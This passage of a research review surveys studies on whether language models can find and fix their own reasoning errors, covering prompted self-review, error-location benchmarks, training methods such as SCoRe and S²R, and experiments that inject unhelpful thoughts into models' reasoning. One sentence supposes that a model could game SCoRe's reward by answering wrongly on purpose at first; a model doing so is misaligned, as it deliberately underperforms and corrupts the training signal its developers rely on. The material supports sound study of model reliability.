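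The prompt in both examples assumes there are problems to find, so Huang and colleagues also tried three less leading wordings on GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 70B. None raised accuracy on either test. GPT-4 Turbo's smallest loss on GSM8K was half a point, which is one answer out of 200 and could easily be chance. Llama 2 fell from 62.0% to 41.5% after two rounds even with its best wording.

Huang and colleagues raised two further objections to earlier work. One was that models had been given poor instructions for some first attempts. In a Self-Refine task, a model had to write a text containing a long list of words, but only the review prompts made clear that it had to use all of them. When Huang and colleagues reran the task with GPT-3.5, review raised coverage of the words from 53.0% to 61.1%. They then put the requirement in the first prompt, which raised coverage on the first attempt to 81.8%.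 Review lowered it to 75.1%.

The other objection was that a review uses several responses, which a developer could instead use for *self-consistency*, which means asking the question several times and taking the most common answer. Huang and colleagues compared self-consistency with a debate in which copies of GPT-3.5 criticised each other's solutions. With nine responses each, debate reached 83.0% on GSM8K and self-consistency reached 88.2%. Debate did improve on the 76.7% reached with a single response, but the gain may have come from having more attempts to choose from rather than from the criticism.

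The title's blanket claim no longer holds. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) found that review without outside information improved on ordinary prompting, most consistently where answers were easy to check. Some strong models gained little, and some weak ones could not do the task well enough to revise usefully. The study did not compare review with self-consistency, so it does not answer the objection about computation. Zhang reported that the score of Phi-4-reasoning, a reasoning model, rose from 74.0% to 78.3% on questions about cause and correlation, but did not claim that the difference is statistically reliable. Some developers now train models specifically to correct themselves, and none of the models in the 2023 tests had that training.

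### BIG-Bench Mistake and backtracking

Huang and colleagues had shown that review often failed, but a review can fail because the model misses the error or because it cannot fix the error. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding and fixing errors separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*.

They first built BIG-Bench Mistake, a collection of 2,186 step-by-step solutions written by Google's PaLM 2 model. The solutions cover five kinds of problem:

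- sorting words alphabetically
- tracking objects as people swap them
- working out an order from clues
- multi-step arithmetic
- "Dyck languages", in which the model has to close a series of brackets in the right order

For each of the first four types of problem, the collection has 255 solutions with a wrong final answer and 45 with a right one. At least three people without special expertise marked the first wrong step in each solution, and they agreed almost perfectly, so the mistakes are clear enough for an ordinary reader to find. A program did most of the marking for the 986 bracket problems.

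In one solution, PaLM 2 has to sort "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity". It places "credulity" and "hypochlorite" correctly and compares the second letters of the other two. Then, in the fourth step, it leaves "hypochlorite" out of the combined list. The final answer still has all four words in the right order, so here too the model recovers without ever mentioning its mistake.

Tyen and colleagues asked five models to find the first wrong step, if there was one. Only an exact match counted. They tried three ways of asking:

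- show the whole solution and ask for the location directly
- ask of each step in turn whether it is correct, yes or no
- ask about each step in turn and have the model write out its reasoning before it decides

GPT-4 did best, with overall scores of 39.8%, 52.9% and 43.4% for the three methods. No other model that Tyen and colleagues tested with all three methods passed 25%. Writing out the reasoning raised GPT-4's score on swapped objects from 65.3% to 90.7%, but lowered its score on ordering from clues from 67.7% to 10.3%. Across the models they compared, the more elaborate methods did worse on solutions with no mistake in them, and they suggest this is because more checks give a model more chances to wrongly report one. They add that using a model's search for mistakes to judge whether the final answer was right also worked poorly, and did little better than calling every solution wrong.

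To test correction, Tyen and colleagues gave PaLM 2 the true location of its own first mistake. Their method, called *backtracking*, works as follows:

1. The model writes a solution at temperature 0, a setting at which it normally picks the likeliest next word each time.
2. The human label gives the first wrong step. If there is none, the solution stays as it is.
3. The experimenters delete that step and everything after it. The model then writes eight new versions of the step at temperature 1, which makes its output more varied.
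4. They keep one version that differs from the original step.
5. The model continues from the new step to a new answer, again at temperature 0.

Tyen and colleagues did not tell the model in the prompt that it had made a mistake or ask it for a critique. For comparison, they also backtracked from randomly chosen locations.

| Task | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location | Right answers spoiled, true location | Right answers spoiled, random location |
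|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Swapped objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Ordering from clues | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

Backtracking from the true location of a mistake could still spoil a right answer, because some solutions contained a mistake but ended correctly. Its effect therefore depends on starting accuracy, as with any review. Tyen and colleagues calculate that, at the rates of correcting and spoiling answers in the swapped-objects task, backtracking would raise accuracy from 50% to 68.6% but lower it from 99% to 92.8%.

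They concluded that the main bottleneck in self-correction is finding the mistake. They also estimated how accurate a mistake-finder would have to be by mixing true locations with wrong ones. On most tasks, once about 60% to 70% of the locations were correct, self-correction fixed a larger share of the wrong answers than it spoiled of the right ones. A small model trained on four of the tasks and tested on the fifth beat the much larger PaLM 2 in four cases out of five, but it found at most 37.7% of the locations, well below that range.

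The results support a more modest version of the conclusion. Across the five tasks, backtracking from the true location of the mistake fixed 403 of 1,524 wrong answers (26%), while backtracking from a random location fixed 190 (12%). Finding the mistake was therefore clearly a bottleneck, but nearly three quarters of the wrong answers stayed wrong even with perfect detection and localisation. Backtracking is a deliberately crude method, and a better one might have fixed more, but the experiment does not show that correction was easy.

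### What the 2024 survey concluded

Kamoi and colleagues reviewed the field in June 2024 and found that many studies had made self-correction look better than it was. Besides the use of known answers in RCI and Reflexion, they criticised work on harmful text in which the first prompt never asked the model to avoid harm. They found no major study in which prompted self-review improved on models' best first attempts, except on tasks unusually suited to it. For example, a model asked to name politicians born in New York can check each name separately, and one asked to make 24 from four given numbers can check its answer by doing the arithmetic.

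The survey found wide agreement that models could revise their answers well when given reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running a program. Training models to give feedback also worked, but many of these studies used more than 100,000 examples. Kamoi and colleagues concluded that generating feedback was the bottleneck, and that recognising errors is easier than avoiding them only on certain tasks that are exceptionally easy to check.

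This resembles Tyen's conclusion but is broader. A program's error message or a trained critic can give a mistake's location, its cause and sometimes the remedy, so success with such feedback does not show that a model could fix its mistakes from their location alone. Among Self-Refine's failures, unsuitable fixes were nearly twice as common as wrongly located mistakes.

### Detection and correction on the same errors

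In Li's tests on 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems, models that flagged more of their errors did not consistently correct more of them, which suggests that finding errors is not the only obstacle. GPT-3.5 flagged 81.5% of its errors and Claude 3 Haiku flagged 10.1%, but they corrected similar shares (26.8% and 29.1%). DeepSeek, by far the most accurate on the first attempt, flagged 56.7% and corrected 16.7%.

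Li concludes more broadly that there is an "accuracy-correction paradox", in which the strongest model corrects the smallest share of its errors. To explain it, Li proposes the "error depth hypothesis", that strong models avoid simple slips, so their remaining errors tend to be misreadings of the problem or faults of logic, which are harder to fix. This resembles the distinction between slips and errors of method in the human studies. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of how models judge a writer's age, already cites the paradox as a finding.

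The evidence for both is thin. DeepSeek made only 30 errors and fixed five of them, so the 95% confidence interval for its correction rate runs from 6% to 35% and overlaps almost completely with the intervals for the other two models. Each model also worked on its own errors, so the comparison mixes differences between models with differences between problems. Li relied on each model's own account of what it had done wrong to identify the error types, even for a model that had recognised only a tenth of its errors. DeepSeek's shares of the error types (44%, 33% and 22%) do not match any whole-number split of 30 errors, so Li may have classified only some of them.

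The detection scores are also hard to interpret, because Li tested detection only on wrong solutions. A model that called every solution incorrect would score 100%. GPT-3.5's high score may therefore reflect a tendency to call solutions incorrect, and its false alarm rate is unknown.

Li also concludes that hints about a mistake's location hurt every model, although DeepSeek did slightly better with them. The other two models did worse, but this does not contradict Tyen and colleagues, who supplied the true locations rather than the models' own guesses.

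A further test supports the idea that many of the repairs came from re-solving the problem. Li gave the models up to three rounds of checking and solving again, and by the end Haiku had fixed 60.8% of its errors and GPT-3.5 67.9%. If each round were an independent attempt with the success rate of the single-round test, three rounds would fix about 64% for Haiku and 61% for GPT-3.5, close to the actual results. By the same calculation, DeepSeek would fix 42%, but it fixed only 20%. The comparison is rough because rounds with the same model are not independent, but it suggests that Haiku and GPT-3.5 could fix many of their errors without recognising them. DeepSeek seems to have had more errors that it would repeat on every attempt, which gives some support to Li's hypothesis.

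Li's results therefore do not establish how detection and correction relate in general. They do suggest that finding errors was not the only bottleneck, because GPT-3.5 flagged four fifths of its errors but left most of its errors uncorrected in a single round.

### Finding the first wrong step in 2025 and 2026

A model can know the right answer to a problem and still have trouble finding the first wrong step in a solution. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, gave six non-reasoning models incorrect solutions to maths problems and asked for the first wrong step. One set had 1,002 student solutions to grade-school problems, with about six steps each. The other had 2,077 solutions to harder problems, with about 13 steps each. Because every solution contained an error, the models could not be penalised for reporting errors in correct solutions.

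On the grade-school set, GPT-4o found the first wrong step in 54.5% of solutions, and in 63.6% when the prompt included a correct reference solution. On the harder set, including the reference raised the score from 39.3% to 43.7%. Guessing would score 18.3% on the grade-school set and 9.5% on the harder one. The reference did not help more because it often used a different method from the student's, so the steps did not match.

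Srivatsa and colleagues then had each model rewrite the student's solution correctly, keeping the student's method, before it looked for the error. This raised GPT-4o's scores to 64.6% and 49.4%. Correcting the solution first made the error easier to locate, much as a person may internally correct a slip before noticing it. But Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model trained to solve maths problems, scored only 19.1% with this approach, down from 45.0% with no reference. It often copied the student's mistake into the "corrected" version and then made further errors to reach the right answer.

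Models were little better at finding the error in a student's solution when they could solve the problem themselves. The kind of error mattered more. When a student had misunderstood the question, models tended to place the error too late, at a step where its consequences had begun to show.

Reasoning models do much better at this kind of task. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* reran BIG-Bench Mistake and compared several of them with GPT-4. The comparison exaggerates the progress, because its GPT-4 scores match those Tyen and colleagues got by asking for the mistake's location directly, with no written reasoning. The table adds GPT-4's best score from their three methods.

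| Accuracy (%) | GPT-4, asked directly | GPT-4, best method | Qwen3-30B Instruct | Qwen3-30B Thinking | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets (Dyck languages) | 17.1 | 44.3 | 15.2 | 38.1 | 88.7 |
| Ordering from clues | 40.7 | 67.7 | 57.2 | 76.8 | 82.7 |
| Arithmetic | 44.0 | 44.0 | 76.0 | 76.4 | 91.0 |
| Swapped objects | 62.3 | 90.7 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 92.0 |
| Word sorting | 35.0 | 44.3 | 2.8 | 50.8 | 64.3 |

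OpenAI's o3 beat GPT-4's best method on all five tasks, though only narrowly on swapped objects. The two Qwen3 models give a better idea of what reasoning training adds, because they are versions of the same model and only the "Thinking" version is a reasoning model. That version did far better than the other on word sorting and brackets but hardly any better on arithmetic or swapped objects. Reasoning training did not guarantee a good result, since a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 25.0% on ordering from clues, below GPT-4. Even o3 missed more than a third of the locations in word sorting, where an ordinary reader can easily see the mistakes.

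The gap between judging steps and finding the first wrong one has also persisted. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which uses records of agents at work, Gemini 3 Flash judged 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first wrong step in only 65.8% of cases. *AgentProcessBench* attributes this gap to early mistakes causing many later ones, since a model can easily see that a late step is wrong without finding the original mistake.

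In more recent models, repair may now fail as often as localisation. *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra other models' wrong solutions without the right answers. GPT-6 Astra marked the errors and wrote a replacement for each faulty step it judged repairable. A second OpenAI model checked 48 of these cases. It confirmed the marked error in 42 and accepted the repair in 33 of those, so six locations and nine repairs failed. The sample is small, and the check could not reveal errors that GPT-6 Astra had missed.

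## 2024 to 2026: training models to correct themselves

Asking models to review their answers often failed, so researchers began training them to do it. The obvious approach is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example texts, in this case wrong answers followed by right ones. Models trained this way tend to pick up the form of a correction without getting much better at correcting their own mistakes.

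### Why examples of corrections are not enough

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash with 500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. The model answered each problem, then was told that its solution might contain an error and that it should correct any it found.

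They built the training examples in two ways. For STaR, they kept the model's own successful revisions, and for Pair-SFT, they joined a wrong answer and a right answer to the same problem into an artificial correction. They also tried adding examples in which both attempts were right. The table includes their own method, SCoRe, which the next part describes.

| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
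|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR, with right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT, with right-to-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

*The last two columns are shares of all problems.*

Every STaR training example showed a wrong answer being corrected, so the model learned to change its answers but not when to keep them. Adding examples in which both attempts were correct stopped the model from changing most of the correct answers it had been getting wrong on the second attempt, but it also halved the number of wrong answers the model corrected. Adding such examples to Pair-SFT produced a model whose second attempt was never better or worse than its first.

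Kumar and colleagues identify two causes. One is *distribution shift*, a mismatch between the mistakes in the training examples and the mistakes the trained model makes. As Pair-SFT training went on, the model got better at fixing a stored set of wrong answers but worse at fixing its own. In programming, Gemini 1.0 Pro could repair 59.8% of another model's faulty programs after Pair-SFT, up from 47.3%, but when the trained model reviewed its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

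The other cause is *behaviour collapse*, in which the model learns to give its best answer first and then repeat it with few or no changes.

### SCoRe: a reward for improving

Reinforcement learning addresses the first cause. The model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, so the model practises on its own mistakes. It does not address the second, because a model can score just as well on the training problems by getting everything right the first time as by improving between attempts. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only correct second attempts, both attempts improved, but the gap between them did not grow.

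SCoRe therefore has two stages. The first rewards right second attempts while a penalty keeps the first attempts close to those of the original model. The model can then raise its reward only by revising better. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be 1 if the first and second attempts are right and 0 if they are wrong. The reward for the second attempt is

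*s*₂ + *α*(*s*₂ − *s*₁),

where *α* sets the size of the bonus and should ideally be above 1. If *α* is 2, fixing a wrong answer earns 3, keeping a right answer earns 1, leaving a wrong answer wrong earns 0, and spoiling a right answer costs 2. A model could in principle exploit this by getting the first attempt wrong on purpose, but first-attempt accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0%, so there is no sign that it did.

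After this training, reviewing its own answers raised the model's accuracy on MATH by 4.4 percentage points, whereas review had lowered the original model's accuracy by 11.2 points. Kumar and colleagues report the difference as a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction. Of that, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 points came from fixing more wrong answers. The SCoRe-trained model had fewer wrong answers to fix, and it fixed 14.5% of them, a modest improvement on the original model's rate of about 10%.

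The programming results are better evidence of repair. On HumanEval, review raised the trained model's accuracy from 52.4% to 64.6%. The trained model fixed 15.2% of all the problems on its second attempt, compared with 7.9% for the original model. The benchmark has only 164 problems, so these percentages represent 25 and 13 repairs.

### S²R: separate rewards for solving and checking

SCoRe's reward depends only on whether the two answers are right, so it does not show whether the model noticed an error. In *S²R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) made checking the solution a separate step. Their models solve a problem and then write a verdict on the solution. They try again if the verdict is "incorrect" and stop if it is "correct".

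Training starts with 3,111 to 4,614 supervised examples per model. Each example contains up to three of the model's own wrong attempts, with a check after each one that rejects it, and ends with a correct solution. The model learns to reproduce the checks and the final solution but not the wrong attempts.

Ma and colleagues compared two ways a model can check its answer. It can solve the problem again and compare answers, or examine the first answer without solving the problem again. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model, re-solving caught 57% of wrong first answers and rejected 9% of right ones. Examining the answer caught 68% of wrong ones but rejected 17% of right ones. They trained the models to examine answers because they thought re-solving was too easily swayed by the original solution.

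The next stage is reinforcement learning, which has two versions. One rewards only a correct final answer. The other rewards each correct solution and each accurate verdict, so a model is rewarded for catching an error even if it then fails to fix it. Both versions made the verdicts more accurate, increased the share of wrong first answers that the models fixed, and reduced the share of right first answers that they changed to wrong ones. This is some of the clearest evidence that training can improve both detection and repair.

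The main accuracy gain is much weaker evidence. Accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 MATH problems, rose from 51.0% to 81.6% after the supervised stage and to 84.4% after reinforcement learning. But training the same model on an equal number of long solutions from another reasoning model raised its accuracy to 80.2%, and Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored 83.2%. Most of the 33-point gain therefore did not depend on learning to check in this particular way. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose only from 48.0% to 49.6% after the supervised stage and to 55.0% after reinforcement learning.

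### How "wait" appeared in DeepSeek-R1

Models can also start checking their work in writing without being rewarded for it. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1 that the company trained by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right and whether the response followed the required format.

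For each question the model wrote 16 responses, and training compared each response with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation.

Suppose that four of the 16 responses are right, and that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Each right response then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes everything in the right responses more likely, including any "wait, let me check". Checking can therefore become more common if responses that contain checks are right more often.

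During training, the model's score on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also came to use words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" five to seven times as often. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) treats "wait" and "alternatively" as common signs that the model is reconsidering what it has written.

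These words are weak evidence that the model learned to catch errors. At about step 8,200, DeepSeek-AI doubled the maximum length of a response, and responses became much longer, which left more room for such words. The model may also have had this habit before reinforcement learning. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that models sometimes reflect before that training, usually to little effect.

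When a model writes "wait", it hasn't always found a mistake. In DeepSeek-AI's best-known example, the model had to solve √(*a* − √(*a* + *x*)) = *x*. It squared both sides twice and reached a correct equation, then wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It went back to the beginning and squared both sides again, although its earlier steps contained no error.

### Training on artificial errors

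Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, so in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried a less demanding method borrowed from self-driving research. Self-driving developers artificially shift the camera's position to train a system to steer back into its lane. Wu and colleagues inserted errors into correct solutions, followed each one with "Ah! I made a mistake", and then gave the correct step. In one multiplication problem, they changed the sum of 9,872 and 86,380 from 96,252 to 106,252. They trained the models to write the admission and the correction but not the error.

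Researchers trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to multiply four-digit numbers and solve 4 × 4 sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the training solutions contained errors. Accuracy on multiplication was less than five percentage points higher than with training on correct solutions alone. On sudoku, it was about ten points higher for the Qwen and Llama models and no higher for Gemma.

To find out why, Wu and colleagues gave the models partial solutions that ended in an error. Some errors were artificial. Others came from a separate version of each model, trained only on correct solutions, and were used to represent the model's natural mistakes. The models detected far more of the artificial errors. Qwen detected 94% of artificial sudoku errors but 8% of natural ones, and in multiplication Gemma detected 83% of artificial errors but 20% of natural ones.

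Qwen also had trouble repairing errors in multiplication. It noticed 78% of the natural errors but corrected only 40%, or about half of those it noticed. When it failed to correct an error, it repeated the original mistake in 25% of cases. Elsewhere, Wu and colleagues write more strongly that models almost always repeated an error they had noticed but not fixed. That is hard to reconcile with the 25% figure, but both describe models that admit a mistake and then make it again.

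Given 10,000 tries at the same step, the program that inserted the artificial errors reproduced at least 95% of the natural multiplication errors exactly, so the artificial errors were not obviously unrealistic. Wu and colleagues argue that the important difference is where the errors occur. A random error usually falls on a step that the model can do correctly, so its own calculation contradicts the written result. A natural error falls on a step that the model gets wrong, and when the model redoes the step, the same wrong result still seems the most likely. Adding randomness to the model's output did not solve the problem. Their explanation fits evidence that people notice a slip most easily when they can already produce the right response.

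Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, report much greater success with artificial errors. They trained models from scratch on computer-generated word problems in which each quantity depends on others. The usual mistake is to start working out a quantity before its inputs are known. They inserted false starts of this kind into the training text, each followed by a marker for going back. With the amount of training text held equal, accuracy on some of the hardest problems rose from 78% to about 95%. Accuracy was highest when there was a 50% chance of a false start before each step.

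Their experiments also separate detection from correction. A detector could tell with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to work out, after small adjustments to a model trained only on correct solutions. When the detector flagged a step, the model went back and retried it, but this raised accuracy on the same problems only from 78% to 80%. Light fine-tuning on false starts and corrections, which changes only a small part of the model, did not teach correction either. Full fine-tuning did, but it took as much computation as the original training.

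At least two differences could explain why this worked when Wu and colleagues' method mostly did not. Ye and colleagues argue that correction requires extensive changes to a model, and their model learned to correct errors from the start of training. The errors in their study were also easier to recover from. Once the model has named a quantity, it can check whether the inputs needed to calculate it are available and, if not, choose another quantity. A model that has added two numbers wrongly has nothing new to look up. Neither study tested which difference mattered more.

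### How often a check changes anything

Reasoning models now check their work frequently. Long and colleagues had GPT-5 label the steps in four models' reasoning on mathematics problems, and often about a third or more of the steps were reflections. In one model, Qwen3-8B, between 40% and 58% of the reflections were rechecks of an earlier result rather than changes of approach. About 85% to 95% of the rechecks only confirmed the earlier result.

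Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, found much the same in eight models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. After a model first reached a possible answer, over 90% of later reflections led to the same answer again, whether right or wrong. In most models, fewer than 2% of these reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one.

A low rate of correction does not prove that a model's checks are poor, because if 95% of its intermediate results are right, even a perfect checker will confirm 95 out of 100. Removing the checks and measuring the change in accuracy is more informative. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first possible answer, its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. The extra reasoning, which made up 30% of the text, had therefore fixed, on balance, about a fifth of the wrong first answers.

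Long and colleagues removed only the rechecks. Whenever a model began one, they inserted a sentence to tell it that the result needed no further checking. This shortened the reasoning by 11% to 13% and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points. They then suppressed a recheck only if more than 80% of the most similar past rechecks had been unnecessary. Accuracy changed by less than a point in either direction, and the reasoning was still 8% to 9% shorter. So most rechecks are unnecessary, but a few improve accuracy. About 30% of the past rechecks in their collection had found an error, compared with 5% to 15% in their main analysis, so the share depends on the problems and on how researchers collect the rechecks.

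Both studies also found that models reflected more on easier problems, so the amount of visible checking is a poor indicator of how much checking a problem needs.

### Checking compared with trying again

Huang and colleagues had objected in 2023 that the computation used for review could go towards more attempts. Mirzaei (2026) tested this more carefully in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, counting the tokens (words or pieces of words) that each method generated and comparing the method with self-consistency (voting among independent answers) at the same number of tokens. The models were versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and each answered 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500.

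Three of the methods had the model inspect its own work. These were picking the best of eight answers, Self-Refine, and a version of Reflexion in which the model reflected and tried again whether or not it thought its answer was wrong. The table shows the difference in accuracy between each method and self-consistency, in percentage points.

| Model and questions | Choosing among eight answers | Self-Refine | Forced Reflexion |
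|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, GSM8K | −7.7 | −6.3 | −5.0 |
| 1.5 billion, MATH-500 | −8.1 | −6.3 | −9.0 |
| 3 billion, GSM8K | −4.9 | −4.7 | −5.3 |
| 3 billion, MATH-500 | −14.1 | −5.1 | −4.2 |
| 7 billion, GSM8K | −2.6 | −3.6 | −5.5 |
| 7 billion, MATH-500 | −2.4 | −6.3 | −10.1 |

All 18 differences are negative. Ten are statistically significant when Mirzaei corrects for the number of methods tested on each model and question set, but only two remain significant when the correction covers all 36 comparisons in the study. The consistent direction is therefore stronger evidence than any single difference.

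The gap for choosing shrinks in the largest model. Mirzaei also compared the model's choice with a count that picks the most common of the same eight answers, so differences in the attempts could not affect the result. Counting was better by 8.0 and 11.3 points for the smallest model, but by only 2.0 and 1.3 points for the largest, which could be due to chance. The largest model mostly chose the most common answer. When it chose differently and one of the two answers was right, the model was right only 20% of the time on GSM8K and 33% on MATH-500, though these figures rest on very few cases.

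The gap for rewriting persisted at all three sizes. In five of the six settings, three rounds of criticism and revision with Self-Refine gave exactly the same accuracy as a single chain of thought. Using the same computation for more attempts raised accuracy.

The original form of Reflexion, which reflects only if the model marks its answer wrong, failed in a different way. The smallest model never reflected because it marked all 300 of its answers correct, although about a quarter of those on GSM8K and half of those on MATH-500 were wrong. Its scores looked respectable only because it used so little compute.

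These small models were not specially trained to correct themselves, and such training may change the result. Kumar and colleagues found that, for a model trained with SCoRe, voting among 32 independent attempts raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while making 16 attempts, revising each once and then voting raised it by 10.5 points.

### Better first attempts or better repair

A model that scores higher after training may be better at fixing mistakes, or it may just make fewer. Kang and colleagues distinguished between these explanations by scoring each model's first possible answer as well as its final one. They tested two reasoning models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. They also fine-tuned ordinary models on solutions cut off after either the first or the sixth possible answer, so that some models were trained on much more reflection than others. The table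 shows their results alongside those for SCoRe.

| Training | Change in first-answer accuracy (points) | Change in what review adds (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, 7 billion parameters | +7.7 | +0.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, 32 billion parameters | +4.6 | +0.3 |
| Fine-tuning on six possible answers instead of one | +3.8 | +0.3 |
| SCoRe, mathematics | +7.4 | +15.6 |
| SCoRe, programming | −1.3 | +9.2 |

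In Kang and colleagues' experiments, nearly all of the improvement came from better first answers, so a reasoning model can improve a good deal without getting noticeably better at correcting its mistakes. Both models in the reinforcement-learning comparison could already write long chains of thought that included reflections, so the result does not show what happened when DeepSeek-R1-Zero first learned to write them.

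Training on more examples of successful correction did not help either. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 6,000 problems and varied the share of solutions that changed a wrong answer to a right one, from none to all. The chance that a wrong answer would be followed by a right one stayed between about 4% and 6%, with no upward trend.

SCoRe is the exception in the table and the only method there that rewarded improvement between attempts. When Kumar and colleagues trained the same model on single attempts alone, it had the highest first-attempt accuracy of any version (61.8%), but accuracy fell to 59.4% after the model reviewed its answers.

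Comparing scores before and after review still cannot separate detection from repair. Ma et al. and Wu et al. could measure the two separately because their models declared an answer or step wrong before trying to replace it. Ma et al. found that reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts improved both abilities. In Wu et al., models trained on artificial errors learned to notice those errors but lost much of that ability when the mistakes were natural.

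## Mid-2025: models that recognise a bad line of thought and still follow it

Some of the models that Wu and colleagues trained on artificial errors admitted a mistake and then made it again. Yang, Lee and colleagues found a related problem in reasoning models in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025). They asked each model to judge a piece of bad reasoning, then placed the same kind of reasoning in the model's own chain of thought and let the model continue from there. When asked, the larger models almost always recognised reasoning that addressed the wrong question, but they often followed it when it appeared in their own chain of thought.

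The simplest example in the paper is the sum (1 + 2*i*)6 − 3*i*, where *i* is the square root of −1. The answer is 6 + 9*i*. The bad reasoning miscopies the sum as (2 + 3*i*)6 − 3*i*. When Yang and colleagues asked a model whether this reasoning solved the given question, it answered no. When the model had to continue from the same reasoning, it gave 12 + 15*i*, the correct answer to the miscopied sum.

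### Four kinds of unhelpful thought

Yang and colleagues call any stretch of a chain of thought a "thought", and prepared four unhelpful kinds. They illustrate all four with the problem of finding *p*(8), where *p* is a polynomial of degree 5 that satisfies *p*(*n*) = *n*/(*n*² − 1) for every whole number *n* from 2 to 7. The answer is 3/56.

- An *uninformative* thought is filler. The example talks about working step by step and ends with "the answer should be the following", but contains no mathematics. Yang and colleagues wrote 15 of these by hand, using phrases that are common in models' reasoning.
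- An *irrelevant* thought solves an unrelated question. In the example, the reasoning is about what plants make during photosynthesis, and it concludes that the answer is sugar. These thoughts came from models' reasoning on other questions in the tests.
- A *misdirecting* thought solves a slightly different question. In the example, the polynomial has degree 3 and the task is to find *p*(6). OpenAI's o4-mini altered the questions, and other models wrote the reasoning.
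- An *incorrect* thought tackles the right question but gets it wrong. The example concludes that *p*(8) is 1/9. These thoughts came from a small, error-prone model that was not one of those under test. It tried each question five times, and Yang and colleagues kept one wrong attempt wherever there was one, which left 1,240 of the 2,064 questions.

They also shortened some irrelevant and misdirecting thoughts, most often to the first 10%. A thought this short often just restates its question and outlines a plan.

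The questions came from AIME 2024, MATH-500, HumanEval, ARC Challenge (school-level science) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). The main results are for five R1-Distill models (7 to 70 billion parameters), which DeepSeek made by training existing models on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Yang and colleagues repeated some of the tests on two other families of reasoning models, s1.1 and EXAONE Deep. They could not test leading closed models such as OpenAI's o1, because users cannot see their chains of thought.

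### Recognising a bad thought when asked

In the identification test, a model read a question and a thought and gave a yes-or-no verdict. The wording depended on the kind of thought:

- For uninformative thoughts, the prompt asked whether the text contained the details needed to solve the question or was "mere rambling".
- For irrelevant and misdirecting thoughts, it asked whether the text had solved the given question or a different one.
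- For incorrect thoughts, it asked whether the text had solved the question correctly.

The prompt also told the model not to solve the question itself. In early trials, models often did so anyway, so Yang and colleagues wrote the first few words of the model's reasoning to start it on the verdict.

The models were best at recognising uninformative thoughts, followed by irrelevant, misdirecting and incorrect ones. Accuracy generally rose with model size, and the large models were nearly perfect on irrelevant thoughts. The smallest model did worst, partly because it did not follow the instruction. In 89% of its errors on full-length irrelevant thoughts, it tried to solve the question instead.

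All five models were much less accurate at judging incorrect thoughts than at solving the same questions from scratch, which contradicts the early assumption that recognising an error is easier than avoiding one. They were also much better at accepting correct thoughts than at rejecting incorrect ones, so they may have tended to approve any reasoning that addressed the right question.

For at least 90% of the incorrect thoughts, each of the four larger models gave the answer "no" a probability either below 5% or at least 95%. A model that wrongly approved a thought was therefore usually almost certain of its verdict, so its confidence gave little warning of the mistake.

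### Continuing from the same thought

In the thought-injection test, Yang and colleagues put an unhelpful thought at the start of a model's chain of thought. They left out the marker that ends the reasoning, so the model could still notice the problem and change course. They compared the model's accuracy with and without the injected thought. A model that always recovered would be at least as accurate with the injected thought as without it.

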